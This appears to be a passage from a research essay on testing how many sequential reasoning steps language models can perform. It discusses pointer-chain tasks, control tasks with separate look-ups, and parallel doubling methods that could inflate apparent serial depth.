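A reply with a short answer can still be long because of the reasoning before it. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), a model trained to find paths through a graph wrote more reasoning when the path was longer, but not when the prompt contained more links. So if a model fails to report the last item of a long chain, the cause could be either the dependence between the links or the amount of text it had to write.

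Another task would narrow this down further, in which the model makes 400 separate look-ups but reports only the alphabetically first result. This takes as many look-ups as following a 400-link chain and reporting only the last item, and the answer is the same length. If the reasoning is also about as long, the main remaining difference is that each link in the chain depends on the one before. The match will not be exact, because the prompt must list the 400 items, and the model can use that list to keep its place.

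Serial depth also depends on the solver's method, as with Sinha and colleagues' running sum. Even a pointer table can be followed with a parallel method. A solver can combine each link with the next to make a table of two-link jumps, then four-link jumps, and so on, covering 400 links in about nine rounds. Each round updates all 1,000 entries, so a model is unlikely to write this out. But a network might do a few rounds internally, and its success on short chains without written reasoning would then overstate how many steps it can perform in sequence.

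Random pointer tables rule out a memorised formula like the one for Tower of Hanoi. But they are unlike most real work, where a person or a model can often tell from the meaning of a step that something has gone wrong. A wrong item in a random table looks as plausible as the right one, so the test may underestimate how well models recover from mistakes on other tasks.
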